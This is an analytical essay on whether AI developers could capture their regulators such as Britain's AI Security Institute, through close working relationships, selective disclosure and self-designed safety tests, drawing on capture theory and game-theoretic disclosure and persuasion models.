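# Relationship-based trust between AI developers and their regulators as a capture risk

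## What capture means and who oversees AI developers

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Scholars developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, trucking and medicines. In artificial intelligence, the concern arises because the public bodies that test or regulate developers depend on them for access to models, for explanations of how the models behave and often for staff. Officials and company researchers meet repeatedly, and many come to trust each other. That trust can make oversight better informed, but it can also make officials slower to doubt what a company shows them.

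Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, the most advanced AI models, for dangerous abilities and the risk of misuse. DSIT, the British science and technology department, says AISI has tested more than 30. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on goodwill. That goodwill proved fragile in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the White House had asked the two companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The administration then dropped its request, as The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and AISI regained access after 17 days.

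Suppose AISI's testers find weak safeguards in a new model, and the developer disputes the finding. The testers must judge a company that can decline to send them its next model. They may also have worked with its safety staff for two or three years, and may like and respect them. If the testers report a milder finding than the data warrant, the reason could be fear of losing access, sincere trust in the company's account, or an honest difference over what the data mean, and an outsider would have difficulty telling which.

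### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014) wrote their definition of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* to stop people from alleging it whenever a regulator disappoints them. They say capture exists when an industry, by its own intent and action, gets regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's own. The definition covers both laws and how officials apply them. Anyone who alleges capture under this definition has a fair amount to prove.

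Anyone who claims that a regulator has been captured has to start by defining the public interest in that case, in a form that someone else could show to be wrong. Carpenter and Moss leave open where the definition should come from. Some people would look to the repeated choices of democratic majorities, others to a welfare economist's analysis of costs and benefits. For AI this step is already hard. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, starting with missing definitions of acceptable harm and of risk thresholds. Where nobody has defined how much risk is too much, critics have no fixed standard for judging how far a regulator has retreated.

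The next requirement is evidence that policy has moved away from that public interest and toward what the industry wants. Older agencies have decades of decisions to compare, but AISI dates only from 2023, so it has little earlier practice against which to show a shift.

The accuser must also show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss do not accept firms' gains as sufficient proof, because firms can gain from a bureaucratic mistake, from coincidence or as a by-product of rules that serve everyone. They do not accept motive as sufficient either, since nearly every regulated firm has one. They concede that such a high standard may cause observers to miss real cases, but judge that false alarms are currently more common. In their view, the American case that comes closest to meeting the standard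 is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the now defunct agency that controlled entry to the airline business, but even there they find proof of industry intent elusive.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency. An institute that words its findings too gently but still catches faults that developers would have missed is at worst weakly captured, and the sensible response is to repair it. A tester would be strongly captured if its approval reassured governments and customers about models it had barely examined, because without a tester the public might at least stay on its guard. The distinction depends on the effect on the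 public rather than on officials' motives, so an agency could in principle act entirely for the industry's sake and still do the public some net good.

### Bought rules, borrowed views and selected facts

The best-known theory of capture does not involve trust. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. Firms want things that only the state can supply, above all barriers to competitors, and politicians supply them in return for support. Stigler's examples were state weight limits for trucks and the licensing of occupations. An AI counterpart would be a licensing scheme that only the largest developers could afford to comply with, adopted because they had lobbied for it.

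Stigler also held that scholars should infer a regulation's true purpose from its actual effects, and treat whoever gained as the intended beneficiary. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote with approval, pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some. Almost any arrangement for AI would look like capture under Stigler's method, because strict licensing and the absence of rules both help incumbents.

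Much of the recent alarm about capture concerns the absence of rules. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when firms get regulation weakened, in either its wording or its enforcement. Most AI oversight bodies have few rules to weaken, so industry influence on them would more likely appear as a softened finding, an unpublished test or a power that no legislature granted.

Material interest can also lead to capture through fear. Carpenter and Moss cite models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but holds back because firms threaten political or legal retaliation. A developer that can end a tester's access poses a similar threat without having to state it. An official who tones down a report for this reason does so knowingly, and may privately think the company is reckless.

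Cultural capture is influence over what officials believe through shared identity, the industry's status and social ties, without bribes or job offers. The suspicion that regulators come to share an industry's views is old. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. He said that the Commission's supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that the older such a body grew, the more it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss fairly object that it contains only a forecast, by a man with an interest in the matter, and does not establish that the Commission went on to do as he expected.

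In his chapter on cultural capture in their volume, the legal scholar James Kwak describes several ways it works. The most relevant to AI testing is repeated personal contact and the trust it builds, or relational capture for short. An official influenced in this way may sincerely report what he believes without realizing that his standards have changed.

In information capture, a firm gains influence by controlling, selecting or flooding the information that a regulator depends on. A developer might show officials a test whose tasks and conditions it chose itself, or send them more documents than they have time to read. Information capture doesn't require a friendly relationship, and either tactic could work on a thoroughly hostile regulator. But it and relationship-based influence reinforce each other, because an official who trusts a company will ask it for less information.

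The right remedy depends on why an official defers to a developer. A legal right to test models would protect an official who fears being shut out, but would do little for one who believes the developer too readily. Reassigning officials to oversee a different company after a few years might help with that second problem, but their replacements would depend just as much on what the developer chooses to disclose.

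Relational capture is hard to square with the requirement of intent. Carpenter and Moss hold that cultural capture, like every other kind, requires firms to have set out to shape officials' thinking for private gain. But a company researcher might be helpful and candid with government testers simply because that is her character, and the testers might come to rely on her and check less. The public would lose the same protection as it would to a deliberate campaign of charm, yet by the Harvard definition no capture would have taken place. It seems best to ask separately whether familiarity makes officials less exacting and whether a company cultivated the familiarity for that purpose. Capture in the strict sense requires both, but the first is enough to justify wanting a safeguard.

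### Why a friendly regulator may not be a captured one

Carpenter and Moss compare the usual evidence for capture to a quarrel between a father and son that neighbours overhear a few days before the father is murdered. The quarrel would justify questioning the son, but it would not be enough to convict him. Friendly relations between a regulator and a firm are evidence of about the same strength. They make capture plausible and give an investigator somewhere to start.

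Leniency has innocent explanations too. The firm may have done well on the test. The official may lack the legal power to do more, or may be holding back on purpose. In a chapter on coal mine safety in Carpenter and Moss's volume, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer propose conditional forbearance as an alternative to capture, in which an inspector is lenient with a firm as long as the firm keeps its side of a bargain. This can protect miners better than a fine for every fault, if the inspector can tell when the firm stops keeping the bargain.

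Dependence on developers also does not reliably lead an institute to flatter them. In late November 2026, AISI said publicly that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An institute completely captured by developers would be unlikely to volunteer this. Still, it is easier for an institute to criticize the methods of a whole field than to publish a finding against one named company, so the statement is evidence against complete capture but does not rule out subtler forms.

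Industry support for a regulator is just as ambiguous. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the US government's testing centre more money and backing. This request fits two readings equally well. A follower of Stigler would say OpenAI is supporting a regulator it expects to be friendly, while others would say it wants competent testing.

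Comparing inspectors gives better evidence of how familiarity affects oversight than impressions or anecdotes do. If an inspector who knows a firm reports fewer faults than a stranger who visits the same firm, and the faults are really there, then familiarity has changed the reporting. The comparison doesn't show whether the firm intended this.

### Who oversees frontier developers in December 2026

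How far these worries apply to a given body depends on what it can demand and how much money it has. AISI is comparatively well funded, with a budget that DSIT (2025) set at £66 million for 2025–26 and planned at £60 million a year from then until 2029–30. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget by ABC News's comparison. A body with so little money can run fewer tests of its own and must rely more on what developers tell it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the White House planned to move three senior CAISSI officials into its own offices.

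The White House settled on a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not published it on 10 September. However, a presidential task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

Legal powers to compel developers are more developed elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, formal powers over the makers of general-purpose models. Two American states have also passed laws, mainly about disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gave duties to the state's Office of Emergency Services and its attorney general rather than setting up a new inspectorate. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, provides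 for an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services. Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are private or non-profit organisations, separate from the developers, that test models or check safety claims.

| Body | Legal powers over developers | Yearly budget, where known | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | None; it tests and does research | £60m planned for 2026–27, per DSIT | Voluntary |
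| CAISSI (US) | None to compel testing | $10m, per ABC News | Voluntary |
| AI Office (EU) | Under the 2024 text: demand documents, evaluate models, require changes or withdrawal; the Commission can fine up to 3% of world turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | – | Compulsory on request |
| Office of Emergency Services and attorney general (California, SB 53) | Receive reports of serious incidents and summaries of risk assessments; seek penalties of up to $1m per violation | – | No right to test; disclosure is compulsory |
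| Office in the Department of Financial Services (New York, RAISE Act) | From January 2027, under the terms agreed at signing: receive incident reports within 72 hours; the state can seek penalties of up to $1m, or $3m for repeat violations | – | No right to test; disclosure is compulsory |
| Third-party evaluators | None | Varies | Voluntary, by agreement with the developer |

Britain may move from voluntary cooperation with AI companies to legal powers over them. *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* (Telecompaper) reports that the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October 2026, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the amendment as granting broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and penalise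 those that refuse. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the ten gaps it identified. Its members wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when a company and the state disagree about safety.

A statute would not remove all of developers' leverage, because most of the leading ones are American or Chinese and can choose where to sell. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. If Smith is right, a developer facing a compulsory test could still bargain over whether and when to release its model.

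Among the bodies in the table, only the AI Office can order a developer to open a model for testing. The AI Act allows this when documents are not enough to judge compliance or when the Office is investigating large-scale risks, and the order can extend to source code. This power removes much of the threat under which AISI works. But it does not give the Office staff who understand a new model as well as the engineers who built it, so EU officials too will have to ask the company to explain what they see.

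## How working relationships can bend a regulator's judgement

When officials ask a company to explain its own model, they have to decide how much to trust the answer. The fullest account of how personal contact affects that decision comes from banking. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) asks why American financial regulators gave banks what they wanted for most of two decades, even though many of the regulators seem to have sincerely believed they were serving the public.

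One of Kwak's cases began in 1992, when Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank for charging credit card late fees that she said broke California law. While the case was in the courts, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main federal regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant Citibank's late fees had to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where it had based its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for Citibank. Kwak grants that the regulator had an arguable case, since freeing banks from fifty sets of fee rules might make credit cheaper. He asks why officials with two arguable positions to choose from so regularly chose the one that suited the banks.

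### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak argues that officials more readily accept a position from someone they regard as one of their own. Laboratory studies have found such loyalty even in groups formed at random. If a bank and a consumer group give an official conflicting accounts and she cannot check either, she will tend to believe the side she identifies with and decide accordingly. In finance, officials usually identified with the banks. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of the financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so an official meeting a bank's representative could easily imagine having that job.

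Kwak gives an example from 2010, when staff setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a new agency with a mandate to protect bank customers, visited a large financial institution. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person said, and explained that they worked for the bank's existing regulator. Regulators of the largest banks usually keep a team on the premises, and this supervisor apparently saw the Bureau's staff as the outsiders. This is only an anecdote, and the supervisor may have meant only that they had been there before the visitors arrived.

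How officials see their job also affects which arguments persuade them. Two officials may want the same thing for the public, but if one sees her job as keeping markets efficient and the other as defending ordinary people against big companies, the first will be quicker to accept the argument that unrestricted late fees make credit cheaper.

Status matters most when an official cannot judge a claim directly and so judges the person making it. Before the financial crisis, banks wanted to use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they had to hold. The existing rules treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, which was widely known to be wrong. The new models had undergone little practical testing, but famous economists supported the theory. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics had a respectable reason to side with the economists, because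 academic endorsement is some evidence that a theory is correct. She also had a worse reason, the prestige of holding the most advanced view in finance.

An official finds it harder to harm the interests of someone she will see again next week, so she may allow another month to fix a fault or describe it more mildly. Kwak quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who left a 2009 briefing at the US Treasury more sympathetic to the officials and wrote, "I have been corrupted, a little." Kwak adds that the only material benefit on offer was cookies. The pressure grows the more often people meet and the more they can see of each other's work. Kwak cites a study of supermarket cashiers, whose speed depended on how productive the colleagues behind them were, but only if they often shared shifts.

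Consumer groups could exert the same pressure, but they seldom have the staff to attend meetings month after month. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, then chair of the US derivatives regulator, said its officials had held 475 meetings in the previous five months, probably more than 90% of them with large institutions or corporations.

### When officials cannot check for themselves

Kwak quotes the economist Willem Buiter, who attributed part of the US Federal Reserve's response to the panic of 2007–2008 to "cognitive regulatory capture". Buiter meant that officials had absorbed the financial industry's aims and its perception of reality "as if by osmosis". Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, used a similar phrase for regulators who solve problems together with a bank when they should be enforcing the rules.

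The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, whose work Kwak summarizes, developed the idea of information capture. American agencies must consider everything that outsiders submit on a proposed rule, and interest groups can exploit this duty by flooding them with complex material. Officials with limited time then take shortcuts. Kwak argues that they also do this when lobbyists fill their diaries. The busier and less expert officials are, the more they judge a document by whether they trust its sender, so flooding an agency with information gives its officials' friendships more influence over their decisions.

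The political scientist Nolan McCarty offers another link between complexity and capture. Baxter, in *Understanding Regulatory Capture*, draws on McCarty's work to argue that regulators with fewer resources have to depend more on the industry they supervise. Kwak also draws on McCarty, noting that an agency may learn more from a firm's behaviour when the two want similar things. A firm has less reason to hide what it knows if it expects the regulator's response to be acceptable. An agency in a complex field may therefore have to choose between keeping its distance from firms and learning from them, and even a level-headed official might defer to firms somewhat to get information.

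### Does AI development fit the pattern?

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where officials resemble the industry's representatives and share many social ties with them. The other conditions he gives are an industry with high standing and a social purpose that officials can share, and technically complex issues where it is unclear who gains from each policy. He also expects industries to put more effort into cultural capture when the law stops them from buying influence through bribes or similar means.

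Kwak wrote about banks, so applying his list to AI takes some judgement. Technical complexity is the easiest condition to confirm. Kwak thought it had become more dangerous in finance because new products kept arriving and statutes and earlier decisions offered little guidance on them. AI testers are in a similar position, since British policy, for example, still doesn't define acceptable harm. AI also meets the condition of high standing. Kwak told the economics publication ProMarket that cultural capture is likely where people see an industry as good or as the future, and that this is "certainly true of technology".

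A shared purpose may be a greater risk in AI than it was in banking. Bank examiners usually know that the managers they deal with want something different from what the law requires. Government AI testers are likely to deal mainly with a developer's safety researchers, who also want to find dangerous behaviour in models. The testers may therefore see no conflict between the researchers' aims and their own, even though the researchers' employer still has a product to release. Staff records would be needed to establish whether testers and developers also share backgrounds and friends.

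Kwak told ProMarket that technology companies often face organized opponents, which ought to limit their influence. Telecoms companies opposed their campaign for net neutrality, for example, whereas lenders in the housing boom had no comparable opponent. AI developers may well face opposition over legislation, but a test before release usually involves only the developer and the testers, so no opponent is there to dispute the developer's explanation of a worrying result.

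### Favours that nobody writes down

Repeated contact can also lead to capture without any affection or admiration. Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, modelled capture as a product of continued dealings between an agency and an interest group. A regulator and a firm that want to exchange leniency for favours cannot rely on a contract, because no court would enforce it. Each side keeps its word because it expects to need the other again. Earlier modellers usually assumed that the lack of enforcement added some cost to secret deals, whereas Martimort derived that cost from the dealings themselves and the institutions around them.

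A model much simpler than Martimort's shows the logic. Each year the regulator overlooks a fault, which is worth *b* to the firm, and the firm then does the regulator a favour that costs it *k*. If the firm skipped the favour one year, it would save *k*, but the regulator would stop overlooking faults and the firm would lose *b* − *k* in every later year. If the firm values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, its future losses come to δ(*b* − *k*)/(1 − δ). It will keep the bargain if that sum is at least *k*, which simplifies to δ ≥ *k*/*b*. If *b* is ten times *k*, even a firm that values next year at a tenth of this one will keep returning favours. The regulator will go along as long as he gains more from the favour than he loses by being lenient.

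For a government tester, the favour could be earlier access to the next model or engineers who answer questions the same day, rather than money or a job, and neither side would have to mention an exchange. The arrangement becomes safer over time as each side learns how reliable the other is. On this reasoning, an old agency is easier to capture than a new one. This drift isn't inevitable, because in Martimort's model the long-run outcome depends on the patience and information of the firm, the regulator and the politicians above them, and institutions can restrict the firm's influence. De Chiara and Schwarz later used a repeated model of this kind to distinguish hidden payments from jobs for former regulators by what each reveals to officials still in post, who can see that a lenient colleague got a good job but learn nothing from a bribe.

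### The case for closeness

Repeated contact also lets regulators and firms cooperate, which many scholars think benefits the public. Baxter, a law professor and former bank executive, argues that some capture is inevitable in finance and may even be desirable, because supervisors and banks need to exchange expertise constantly. He accepts that such closeness distorts perceptions over time. Reiss (2012) wants scholars to stop name-calling and study empirically when a close relationship serves the public and when it undermines regulation.

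*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) gives the most fully developed argument for cooperation. Scholz compared two pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and the local agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions by more than the legally required scrubber would have, at much lower cost. In another, a firm fought a similar rule in court for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as inefficiently as it could. Scholz put rough yearly figures on both outcomes, then added hypothetical figures for what would happen if one side took advantage of the other.

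| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies willingly | 100 tons of pollution removed; firm pays $2m | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4m |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1m | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3m |

The firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other does. If they met only once, they would end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons and $2 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties acting in their own interest both do worse than if they had cooperated.

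When the same parties meet repeatedly, one that cheats gains once and then faces retaliation. If each side starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, cooperation will last, on Scholz's figures, provided both sides value the next encounter at least half as much as the present one. Scholz concludes that an agency should punish evasion promptly but return to cooperation when the firm does.

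Cooperation does more than lower the cost of compliance. Scholz points out that no rulebook covers every hazard, and that an inspector who faithfully enforces each rule may miss a worse danger that the rules don't cover. Firms are more willing to report a newly discovered problem if they expect help with it than if they expect another rigid rule. Such early warnings could be very valuable in AI, because the developer will often be the first to notice a new danger and the rules still cover little. Cooperating with good firms also gives inspectors more time for bad ones.

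Scholz also cites evidence that trust can be exploited. In one study, many inspectors from the US workplace safety agency recalled at least one firm that had duped them after they grew used to its cooperation and started to inspect it casually. Even in the successful Californian case, the firm sent formal letters about its progress, but the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by telephone. The agency was tacitly consenting to a plan that departed from the legal requirement, without knowing whether the firm's estimates were accurate. An outsider who found those letters and no written replies might reasonably have suspected capture.

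The law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite built a general theory of enforcement, called responsive regulation, on similar reasoning. In *The Benign Big Gun*, a chapter of their book on the theory, they report that inspectors who act like tough law enforcers when they arrive learn little, while friendly ones learn things they can later use to be tough. Braithwaite often saw a coal mine's safety director or a nursing home's head of nursing take an inspector aside. The manager would say that head office had refused to pay for some improvement but would give in if the inspector insisted, and would then show the inspector where to look. A safety researcher at an AI company could do the same for a government tester she trusted.

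Such tips depend on the inspector's power to enforce the rules. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that people inform on others partly because they fear being punished themselves, and they wouldn't fear an agency that never punishes. They recommend an enforcement pyramid, in which an agency starts with persuasion and escalates through warning letters and fines to prosecution and the loss of a licence. An agency whose only sanction is drastic will rarely dare to use it, and firms will know this.

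Their argument therefore supports friendliness more at some AI oversight bodies than at others. In Scholz's model, cooperation lasts only because each side can retaliate. The EU's AI Office can turn to its legal powers when persuasion fails. AISI has no legal powers, so although good relations can still make developers more candid with it, it can do little more than criticize a company in public if that company exploits its trust.

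Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) observe in *Tripartism* that the conditions that help cooperation develop between regulators and firms often encourage capture and corruption too. The usual remedies, such as rotating staff or limiting their discretion, make cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite propose admitting public interest groups as a third party. As Kwak describes the scheme, a group would have full access to the regulatory process and could itself take action against violations that the agency ignored. Competition among groups for the role should make it harder for a firm to win over the group as well as the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude, to their own surprise, that some forms of capture are desirable, and they hope that a third party could prevent the harmful ones.

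A critical review, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, objects that they underrate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and in how many ways. The objection has some force, because a group that attends every meeting will also form relationships with the company. Today's third-party evaluators don't fill the role either, because they cannot enforce anything if the public regulator fails to act.

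### Telling capture from persuasion and ideology

Kwak admits that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. Officials always have several reasons for what they believe, and social influence mostly strengthens beliefs that respectable arguments also support. When critics asked how he could show that cultural capture happens at all, Kwak fully conceded the problem in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), remarking that it is hard to find data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

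Kwak did offer one case in which he thought the influence was visible. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, had investigated Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment called ABACUS. James Kidney, a veteran lawyer at the Commission, wanted to pursue senior executives, but colleagues opposed him. One of them, Reid Muoio, wrote in an email of "good people who have done one bad thing". Kidney had warned in another email against adopting the thinking of those behind such deals. Muoio's words are good evidence of sympathy with the people under investigation, but weaker evidence that sympathy decided the matter, since Kwak says he cannot judge whether the Commission could have won the broader case.

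An official may accept a developer's safety argument because of the evidence or because of a relationship with the developer. An official who relied only on the evidence would have accepted the same argument from a stranger. An agency could test for this by giving the argument to two groups of reviewers and telling only one group who wrote it. If the reviewers who were told accept the argument more often, something besides its content has affected their judgement. Their greater trust could still be reasonable, because a company that has been accurate for three years has earned some trust. The agency would have to check whether the reviewers' trust matched the company's record.

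Officials who were persuaded by evidence should change their minds when the evidence changes. Kwak argues that beliefs people adopt for prestige or belonging are harder to change. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalization was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice chair criticized him strongly, and the Fed did not change its policy. The episode counts against the idea that the Fed was simply following the evidence, but a convinced believer in free markets would have reacted the same way.

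Kwak accepts that ideology explains much of the deregulation he describes. Presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed officials who had long favoured looser rules. Such officials would be lenient even with firms they had never dealt with. An official influenced by a relationship would be lenient mainly with the firms she knew, so researchers can separate the two causes by comparing how the same official treats familiar and unfamiliar firms. They can also ask officials how strongly they identify with the industry, as a survey of Dutch financial supervisors did, though officials may not recognize the influence in themselves.

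How a regulator behaves near the end of a working relationship could help to show whether he is lenient out of affection or in exchange for favours. If he is lenient only because he expects something in return, he has less reason to continue once he knows he will soon stop dealing with the firm, unless he hopes for a job there. A regulator who has come to like the firm's people, or to see the world as they do, would probably stay lenient until the relationship ends.

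Familiarity can also make an official better at her work. An inspector who knows a firm well may report fewer problems because she recognizes false alarms or because she has become lenient, and the drop in her findings would look the same either way. Comparing her findings with those of an inspector who doesn't know the firm distinguishes these explanations only if someone also establishes what was wrong there, for example from faults that come to light later. If she has become more expert, she should have left few serious faults unreported.

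## What a regulator can learn from a demonstration the developer designs

An official with no ties to a company still has to decide how much weight to give the company's evidence. This is hardest when the evidence is a demonstration, meaning a test, briefing or display whose content and conditions the developer chooses. Economists have studied similar situations since about 1980, usually ones in which a seller knows more than a buyer. Their results suggest how much a careful regulator can learn from a demonstration, and how much she loses by trusting the developer too readily.

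### What silence reveals

The most encouraging result comes from *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), which analyses a salesman who can conceal any of several facts about a product but cannot lie about them. Milgrom meant the analysis to cover regulated firms and their regulators too. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything the salesman conceals is unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman can do no better than disclose everything.

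Suppose a developer holds a verified safety score for a new model, from 1 (worst) to 10, with every score equally likely. If the regulator treats a missing score as average, or 5.5, any developer with a 6 or more will publish. She then knows that a silent developer has 5 or less, which averages 3, so developers with a 4 or 5 will publish too. This repeats until only a developer with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing. The regulator needs no legal power to get the score, as long as she assumes the worst when she doesn't see it. Sanford Grossman reached the same result at about the same time, and Milgrom and John Roberts extended this analysis in 1986. In laboratory experiments, though, people are often less suspicious of silence than the theory requires.

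Milgrom stated that the result depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is withholding something, which in effect means being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A regulator can notice a missing result from a standard test that every developer has to run, but not from an internal test she has never heard of.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One reason is that investors may not know whether the manager has a forecast. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Disclosure and Choice*, use Dye's approach so that Milgrom's reasoning no longer applies, since silence may mean that there is no evidence to show.

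In the scoring example, suppose there is an even chance that the developer never ran the test. Developers with scores from 1 to 4 now do best to say nothing, and a rational regulator will treat silence as a score of about 4.6, because most silent developers have nothing to report. A developer with the worst possible result gains a great deal from the regulator's uncertainty. If she is 90% sure that the developer ran the test, only scores of 1 and 2 stay hidden, and she treats silence as a score of 2.9. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (Dye) later reports a similar result for investors, in which a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has information. A regulator may therefore gain as much from a complete list of the tests a developer has run as from another set of favourable results.

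Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports as many of his best items as she can absorb, and she assumes the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. She can still learn from his selection because she knows how many items he had to choose from. Without that number she could easily be misled. A model that refuses dangerous requests half the time would refuse ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so ten refusals out of ten would be strong evidence that a model refuses more often than that. But a developer who tried twenty requests on the model that refuses half the time would probably have about ten refusals to show a regulator.

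The freedom to hide failures can also affect what people choose to build. Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example with two projects, one certain to be worth 4 and the other equally likely to be worth 0 or 6. If an observer expects the first project but cannot see which one was chosen, the person choosing does better with the gamble, because he can reveal a 6 and hide a 0. The observer learns to expect this, and when evidence is available no more than half the time, the chooser always picks the gamble, even though it is worth only 3 on average. Similarly, a developer might prefer a safety method that occasionally produces an impressive demonstration to one that works better overall but is less impressive to watch. The distortion disappears if a challenger who wants the observer to think badly of the project is as likely as the chooser to have evidence about it. This gives some support to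 Ayres and Braithwaite's idea of admitting a third party, provided that party has its own access to the facts.

### A test designed to pass

Making developers publish every result would not be enough if they also designed the tests. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who must report everything his investigation finds, but who chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor only wants convictions, yet he can still get her to convict 60% of defendants.

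The same arithmetic applies to the release of AI models. Suppose that 30% of new models are safe, that both sides know this, and that the regulator approves a model if she is at least 50% confident that it is safe. With no test she would reject every model, and with a perfect test she would approve 30%. The developer can get more models approved by designing a test that every safe model and 3/7 of the unsafe ones pass. Out of 100 models, 30 safe and 30 unsafe ones pass. A model that passes is therefore 50% likely to be safe, which is just enough for the regulator to approve it. She approves 60% of all models, and half of those are unsafe.

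More generally, if the regulator believes that a share *q* of models is safe and requires confidence *t*, the developer can let a share *x* of unsafe models pass, where

*x* = *q*(1 − *t*) / [(1 − *q*)*t*]

as long as *q* is below *t*. The developer doesn't have to falsify or hide any result, or even know which models are unsafe. It only has to make the tasks easy enough for the right proportion to pass.

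The regulator learns something from the test, since any model that fails is certainly unsafe. But she makes the right decision on 70 models out of 100, the same number she would get right by rejecting them all unseen, so the developer gets the whole benefit of the test.

A stricter standard helps the regulator considerably. If she requires 90% confidence, the developer has to offer a test that only one in 21 unsafe models can pass. She then approves 33% of models, and one in ten of those is unsafe. Every safe model still passes, so strictness has no downside in this example. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver who could commit to refusing anything short of certainty would force the sender to reveal everything.

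Sympathy has the opposite effect. If a regulator comes to share the developer's eagerness to release and requires only a 40% chance that a model is safe, rather than 50%, she will approve 75% of models, and 60% of those will be unsafe. McCarty suggested that agencies may learn more from firms whose aims they share, but Kamenica and Gentzkow find that closer agreement can either increase or decrease how much a sender reveals. It can decrease because persuading a sympathetic receiver takes less information.

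### The cost of unearned trust

Trust can also mislead a regulator whose standard stays the same by making her too optimistic before she sees any evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume both sides start with the same belief, so the figures that follow extend their example and are not in their paper.

Suppose that years of friendly contact have persuaded the regulator that 45% of models are safe, when the true figure is still 30%. The developer can now let 9/11 of unsafe models pass. She expects 45 safe and 45 unsafe models out of every 100 to pass, which just meets her 50% standard, but 30 safe and about 57 unsafe ones pass. She therefore approves about 87% of all models, and about 66% of those are unsafe. She decides correctly in only 43 cases out of 100, compared with 70 if she rejected every model. If she had believed that half of all models were safe, she would have approved every model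 without a test.

A stricter approval standard limits the damage from this mistake. If the regulator still wrongly believed that 45% of models were safe, but required a 90% probability of safety before approving one, she would approve 36% of models. About 17% of those would be unsafe, rather than the 10% she was willing to accept. If 45% of models really were safe, she would be right to start from that figure.

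The regulator could also run her own test. Take the regulator who correctly believes that 30% of models are safe and requires 50% confidence. Suppose her test never fails a safe model and catches half of the unsafe ones that passed the developer's test. If the developer leaves its own test unchanged, she approves 30 safe and 15 unsafe models out of 100, and the unsafe share of her approvals falls from 50% to 33%.

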